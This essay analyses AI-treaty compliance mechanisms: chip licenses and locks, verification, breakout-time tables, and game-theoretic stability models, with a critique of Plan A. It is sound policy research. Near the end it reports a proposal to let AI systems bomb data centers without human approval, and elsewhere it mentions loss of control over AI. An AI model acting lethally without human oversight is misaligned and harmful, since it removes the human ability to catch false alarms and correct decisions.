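| Never defeated | 840,000 in the first week, then 2.05 million on unlicensed chips | 110 days | 105 days |
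| Secretly defeated beforehand | 120,000 chips throughout | 24 days | 19 days |

Replacing a lock that lasts 90 days with an unbreakable one adds only a little over two weeks, because the run is already 86 percent complete on day 90. The time a stronger lock adds depends on how many chips have no lock. The next table varies that number while keeping the state's total at 120,000 chips.

| Unlicensed chips | Breakout time if the lock lasts 30 days | If it lasts 90 days | If it never fails |
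|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 46 days | 104 days | 418 days |
| 10,000 | 45 days | 100 days | 212 days |
| 20,000 | 43 days | 93 days | 110 days |
| 40,000 | 39 days | 58 days | 58 days |
| 60,000 | 36 days | 41 days | 41 days |

Once the state has about 25,000 unlicensed chips, roughly a fifth of its total, those chips alone can finish the run by day 90, so improving a 90-day lock gains nothing. With a 30-day lock, the state would need about 89,000 unlicensed chips before improving the lock stopped helping. Collecting half of the example state's unlicensed chips lengthens the breakout by a week with a 90-day lock and by 102 days with an unbreakable one.

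The eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare focus more on controlling monitored chips than on finding hidden ones. If a state has a large stock of old chips, finding hidden chips seems more important.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's more hopeful estimate that the United States and China could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. If only 1.5 percent of the example state's chips escaped, it would have 1,800 without a lock. An unbreakable lock on the rest would then hold the state back for about three years, and a 90-day lock for 106 days, so the delay would depend almost entirely on how long the lock lasted. But 1.5 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips is about 300,000, and a single state that held all 300,000 could finish the run in ten days.

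### The case for locks

Under verification alone, a state can use all its chips for the forbidden project as soon as it decides to. Aarne and Petrie call this reserve of unrestricted computing power a *compute overhang*. If the agreement collapsed, every member could immediately use its chips for the training methods it had banned. The resulting race might be faster and more dangerous than the one the agreement had stopped.

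The overhang grows if a treaty limits how states use chips but lets them keep building more. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes this criticism of Plan A, which would halt progress in AI software from about 2030 while computing power increased about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The concern is an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve the next AI systems faster and faster. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. One that would have lasted a year without the deal would last about two weeks if the deal failed in 2033, and less than a day if it failed in 2040.

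Under Plan A, companies must publish their new algorithms, and a joint body decides which are too dangerous to use. This adds to the danger if a state leaves the agreement, because it could adopt the banned algorithms at once. A lock could not stop the state from knowing about them, but it would limit the computing power available to run them.

The value of verification also depends on what other governments are willing to do once they know of a violation. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider a world in which countries keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. They think this is stable only if rivals can monitor and sabotage the projects, and they expect that either condition could change. Security at an AI project would have to stop terrorists from stealing its models while still allowing a rival government to get in.

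Refusing a license is milder than sabotage. It hurts nobody, and the approvers can reverse it by signing again, so they can act on evidence that would not justify an air strike. If the lock lasts 90 days, it gives the example state's rivals 69 more days to negotiate before they have to consider force.

### Why verification alone may be more stable

Aarne and Petrie nevertheless conclude that an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable, provided that complying with its rules removes the risks. They argue that if no chips have locks, a rival that detects a breakout can abandon the limits the same day, so the first state to break them gains little. But if all chips have locks and one state has secretly found a way around them, its rivals must look for their own bypass while that state is already training.

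Suppose the example state has a rival with the same chips and seven days of allowance. The rival notices the breakout on day 5 and starts the same training run that day.

| Agreement | Example state finishes | Rival finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Verification only | Day 24 | Day 29 |
| Ruleset, where the state has a bypass and can veto new rules | Day 24 | Day 150 |
| Licenses, where the state has a bypass and can veto the rival's renewals | Day 24 | Day 115 |
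| Licenses, where the state has a bypass but others can renew the rival's licenses | Day 24 | Day 29 |
| Licenses, where the state has no bypass and others can renew the rival's licenses | Day 110 | Day 29 |

The danger Aarne and Petrie describe therefore comes from the veto as much as from the lock. A chip with a valid license can run any workload. If the other approvers keep renewing the rival's licenses, it can respond as quickly as it could without locks, and it finishes 81 days ahead of the state that broke the treaty if that state has no bypass. A ruleset restricts the rival more, because it blocks the forbidden run on the rival's chips until the approvers sign new rules.

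An agreement between two powers is the most vulnerable. If each power's chips need the other's signature to run, a state that can bypass this requirement can shut down its rival's chips on the day it breaks the treaty. The same could happen in a larger agreement if major states insisted on vetoes. Aarne and Petrie think that even the possibility of a one-sided failure might keep key states from joining an agreement based on rulesets.

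### When does breaking the agreement pay?

Aarne and Petrie support their conclusion with a simple model of two states, each of which can keep the agreement or break it. Once one breaks it and the other finds out, both race. The model has four quantities:

- U(C) is the value to a state of both sides keeping the agreement, which the model sets at 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race, so U(W) = 2 means that winning is worth twice as much as the agreement.
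- P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or a loss of control over AI.
- P(W|D) is the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins the race, if no catastrophe happens.

A state that breaks the agreement gets U(W) only if the race avoids catastrophe and it wins. The model gives both losing and catastrophe a value of zero. The expected value of breaking the agreement is therefore U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D), and keeping it is the better choice when that is less than 1:

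- U(W) · (1 − P(doom)) · P(W|D) < 1

With U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 0.1, the product of the first two factors is 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, so the agreement is stable if P(W|D) is below 1 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 0.74. A state would gain by breaking out only if its odds of success were better than about three to one.

Both inputs, U(W) and P(doom), are judgments. Aarne and Petrie argue that U(W), the value of winning, would be between 2 and 10 if states valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size, and close to 1 if states mostly wanted to keep what they had. They choose 1.5 as a compromise. For P(doom), they start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. They double that figure because they expect an uncoordinated race to be more dangerous than the average future. The result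 is more sensitive to U(W) than to P(doom). If U(W) is 2 instead of 1.5, the threshold drops from 0.74 to 0.56, just above even odds.

The paper incorrectly states that cooperation is stable whatever the odds of winning, P(W|D), if P(doom) exceeds 1/U(W). The correct threshold is 1 − 1/U(W), because P(W|D) can be at most 1 and cooperation is therefore certain to be stable when U(W) · (1 − P(doom)) < 1. The two formulas agree only when U(W) is 2. For U(W) = 1.5, the correct threshold is 33 percent instead of 67. For U(W) = 4, it is 75 percent instead of 25, so the published formula would label cooperation stable in some cases where racing is very tempting. The error does not affect the 0.74 figure.

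The choice between verification and locks affects the model mainly through P(W|D). Quick detection keeps it near 0.5, because both states start racing at almost the same time. Nobody knows how to convert a lead in days into a chance of winning, but suppose a five-day lead gives the first state a 55 percent chance and a 91-day lead gives it 85 percent. With the values above, breaking the agreement is then worth 0.74 with the five-day lead and 1.15 with the 91-day lead, compared with 1 for complying.

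A state without a bypass would lose the use of its own chips while its rivals' chips kept working, and its chance of winning might be well below one half. Locks thus discourage most states more than verification does, but encourage the one state that has found a way around them. Other governments may not be able to tell which kind of state they are dealing with, so Aarne and Petrie's argument is persuasive for any lock that could have a hidden firmware flaw. It is weaker for a lock that a state can defeat only by working on each chip, since the state could not unlock many chips in secret.

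### If a few hours were enough

Aarne and Petrie make an exception for cases where a state could do catastrophic damage or gain a decisive advantage by breaking the rules briefly. Its rivals would have no time to respond, so verification alone would be "unstable and dangerous" and a ruleset would be more stable. But good verification would expose a violation almost immediately, so the state would have to succeed within perhaps a few hours. In April 2025 they did not find that particularly plausible.

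It remains implausible for a large training run. The example state needs 24 days, and even the 1.12 million chips attributed to China would need 2.6 days at full H100 speed. Automated AI research is a more serious possibility, because AI systems do much more of that research now than when Aarne and Petrie wrote. A state might get what it wanted by using its existing models to develop better ones.

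Forethought uses an estimate that every tenfold increase in computing power makes automated research five times faster, which gives a rough idea of how distant the exception is. Suppose that the research would take a year to reach a decisive capability with today's computing power. To do it in a day, it would have to run 365 times faster, which would take about 4,600 times as much computing power. If computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's example, that is about six years away. Gan assumes that each tenfold increase speeds up research only about threefold, which would make it eight and a half years. If the research needed only a month with today's computing power, the one-day version would be possible within three and a half years on Forethought's figure.

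Automation has therefore made the exception more plausible, but mainly for agreements that last for years and let states keep adding chips. Forethought leans towards limiting new chips first and letting software improve slowly, because governments could later allow more chips but would be very reluctant to destroy data centers they had built. The drawback is that smaller AI systems that improve through new, less transparent methods are probably harder to supervise than systems that improve through more computing. Software advances are also more likely than hardware to leak to secret projects.

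If a few hours were decisive, an operating license with seven days of allowance would not help, because the state would finish long before its chips stopped. Only a ruleset acts from the first minute, but it would have to recognize automated AI research as a forbidden computation. That is harder than recognizing a large training run, because automated research consists mostly of running existing models and training small new ones.

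### Unequal states, missed violations and bearable defeats

The model assumes the two states are equally strong. A state that is ahead has less reason to join. With Aarne and Petrie's values, a leading state with an 80 percent chance of winning would get 1.35 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, slightly more than the 1 it gets from the agreement. If that state put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent instead of 10, racing would be worth 0.96 and it would join. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker state could also offer concessions. In this example, raising the value of the agreement to the leading state by a tenth would be enough.

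Equality may cause more trouble after the agreement begins. In Gan's model, a country that is behind has to catch up before it can benefit from cheating, which gives the leader time to respond. Between equals, any secret progress puts the cheat ahead at once, so whether the agreement holds depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. Gan calculates that the two countries will pay for enough monitoring only if a secret advance takes at least 6.9 months to become decisive. If a six-month lead is decisive, equal rivals cannot sustain the agreement. If it takes a 12-month lead, they can sustain it for about a year, compared with about 19 months for Gan's unequal pair. These figures depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, but they show that equality, which Aarne and Petrie assumed for simplicity, is not a favorable case for verification.

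Aarne and Petrie also assume that violations will be detected and that only the speed varies. Gan treats detection as a matter of chance. If inspectors find violations at an average rate of m per day, their chance of finding one within w days is 1 − e^(−mw), so a window four times as long gives the same chance at a quarter of the rate. This suggests that locks and verification could support each other. To have a 90 percent chance of discovering a disguised run before it finishes, inspectors would need to find violations within 10 days on average if the run took 24 days, but within 40 days if a lock stretched it to 93.

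Reducing monitoring because the chips have a lock would be dangerous if the state could bypass it. Inspectors who had planned for a 93-day run would have only a 45 percent chance of discovering a 24-day run in time. A treaty should therefore keep its monitoring strong enough to work without the lock.

The threshold for P(W|D) also depends on the assumption that losing is as bad as catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would probably prefer being conquered by people to being destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.5, half as much as the agreement, a state would risk less by breaking out, and the threshold would drop from 0.74 to 0.61.

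It could also undermine the argument that a rival will respond at once. In Gan's main example, survival is worth 1 to each country, full control of the world's future is worth another 4, and a race gives each an even chance of that control. If the leader discovers that the other country has cheated, and the risk of catastrophe is 40 percent, restarting its own program brings an expected gain of 0.6 × ½ × 4 = 1.2 from the chance of control. Restarting also reduces its payoff by 0.8, with 0.6 from development and 0.2 from the added danger to its survival. Because the gain is larger than the loss, the leader restarts, and its threat to do so is believable.

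If a race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, the control is worth only 0.4, which is less than the development costs alone, so the leader does better to let the cheater go ahead. When Gan uses the catastrophe risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, no amount of monitoring deters cheating during the first six months of the pause. The leader's threat to race becomes believable later, because safety research has made a race less deadly.

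Relying on verification alone has a serious weakness. Governments would probably sign an AI treaty because they thought a race might kill everyone, and the more firmly they believed that, the less they would want to answer a breakout by racing. They would need another response, such as sabotage or refusing licenses.

A stable agreement can also be dangerous. If the compute overhang raised P(doom) from 10 percent to 30, the threshold for P(W|D) would rise from 0.74 to 0.95, and a state would hardly ever benefit from breaking the agreement. Aarne and Petrie note this effect. But a breakdown would then be three times as likely to end in catastrophe, so verification alone would be safer only if it made a breakdown less than a third as likely. Their model does not show whether it would.

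### Combining the designs

Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare combine the designs to some extent, with both on-site inspectors and either kill-switches or licensing. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would add its technical controls in stages. At first, inspectors would have continuous access to the chips while the coalition developed tamper-resistant mechanisms for them. Those mechanisms would then allow more uses with fewer inspections. This order has an advantage in a breakout, because inspectors would already be in place if the mechanisms proved flawed.

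A more limited combination is to verify how states use their declared chips and use licenses only against chips that go missing. Long licenses would suit this. With 90-day licenses, a hidden chip would stop within three months, but no approver could suddenly shut down a rival's chips, because they would usually have weeks of allowance left. The rival could therefore respond to a breakout almost as fast as under verification alone. However, the licenses would not delay the example state either if it left just after a renewal. If 10,000 hidden chips kept a full 90-day allowance, they could do 31 percent of the forbidden run before they stopped. Petrie's security blocks would prevent this by erasing the allowance whenever someone unplugged the chips.

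Other combinations are meant to make a secret bypass less likely. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could design the sealed enclosures for the other bloc's chips, so that the designers would want the lock to hold. The designers would need to be kept away from the finished chips in case they had left themselves a way in. This arrangement would not work for the processor that checks licenses, because a deliberate flaw there could let one bloc shut down the other. Aarne and Petrie would instead put two of these processors in each device, one from each bloc, and lock the device if their outputs differed. They give an increase in overhead from 5 to 10 percent as an example of what states might accept. Both blocs would still have to trust whatever compares the two outputs.

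Plan A would go further and move the chips abroad. According to Forethought, nearly all American data centers would be in Mongolia, and their chips would need encrypted "continue" messages from China to keep running. Chinese data centers would be in Canada and depend on messages from the United States. If either country broke the deal, the other could stop sending messages and destroy the violator's data centers.

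Moving the chips abroad matters because a state that breaks out normally has unlimited physical access to them. Suppose the example state's licensed chips are abroad, its unlicensed ones are at home, and the host cuts power to the licensed chips on day 6, a day after other states detect the breakout. The state gets 720,000 chip-days in the first six days, and finishing with the 20,000 chips at home takes another 109 days.

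| Arrangement | Breakout time if the lock holds | If the state has secretly defeated the lock |
|---|---|---|
| 90-day licenses, renewed just before the breakout | 24 days | 24 days |
| Seven-day licenses | 110 days | 24 days |
| Licensed chips abroad, power cut on day 6 | 115 days | 115 days |

Of these arrangements, only moving the chips abroad gives other states more time once the lock has failed, but it depends on the host being willing and able to act. Forethought warns that a state could land troops to defend its data centers, so it proposes banning that state from keeping forces near the host country. The state could also copy its models and algorithms home before the power went off. Friedman objects that Plan A treats hosts such as Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, although they would have their own interests and would bargain over sovereignty and security guarantees.

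The other power might also decide not to carry out its threat. *AI 2040: Is It Actually a Deal?*, an essay critical of Plan A, argues that the plan describes in detail how each side could destroy the other's computing power but gives almost no procedure for making decisions. Forethought considers the decision the weakest point. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed the American data centers, China would expect to lose its own in return. It might also end up further behind. In Plan A's projection for 2040, China has slightly more than half as much computing power as the United States. But after mutual destruction, each country would have only the older chips it keeps in storage, and China's stock of those is a tenth of the American one.

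Withholding "continue" messages would avoid the bombing but not this imbalance, because the United States would withhold its messages too. Forethought raises the possibility of making the threat more believable by letting AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval once they detect a violation. A false alarm would then be much harder to correct.

A third AI power would complicate the plan further. If Europe caught up, it would presumably have to put some data centers within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States would then have to rely on China to help stop a European breakout. If China and Europe broke out together, the United States could not stop them.
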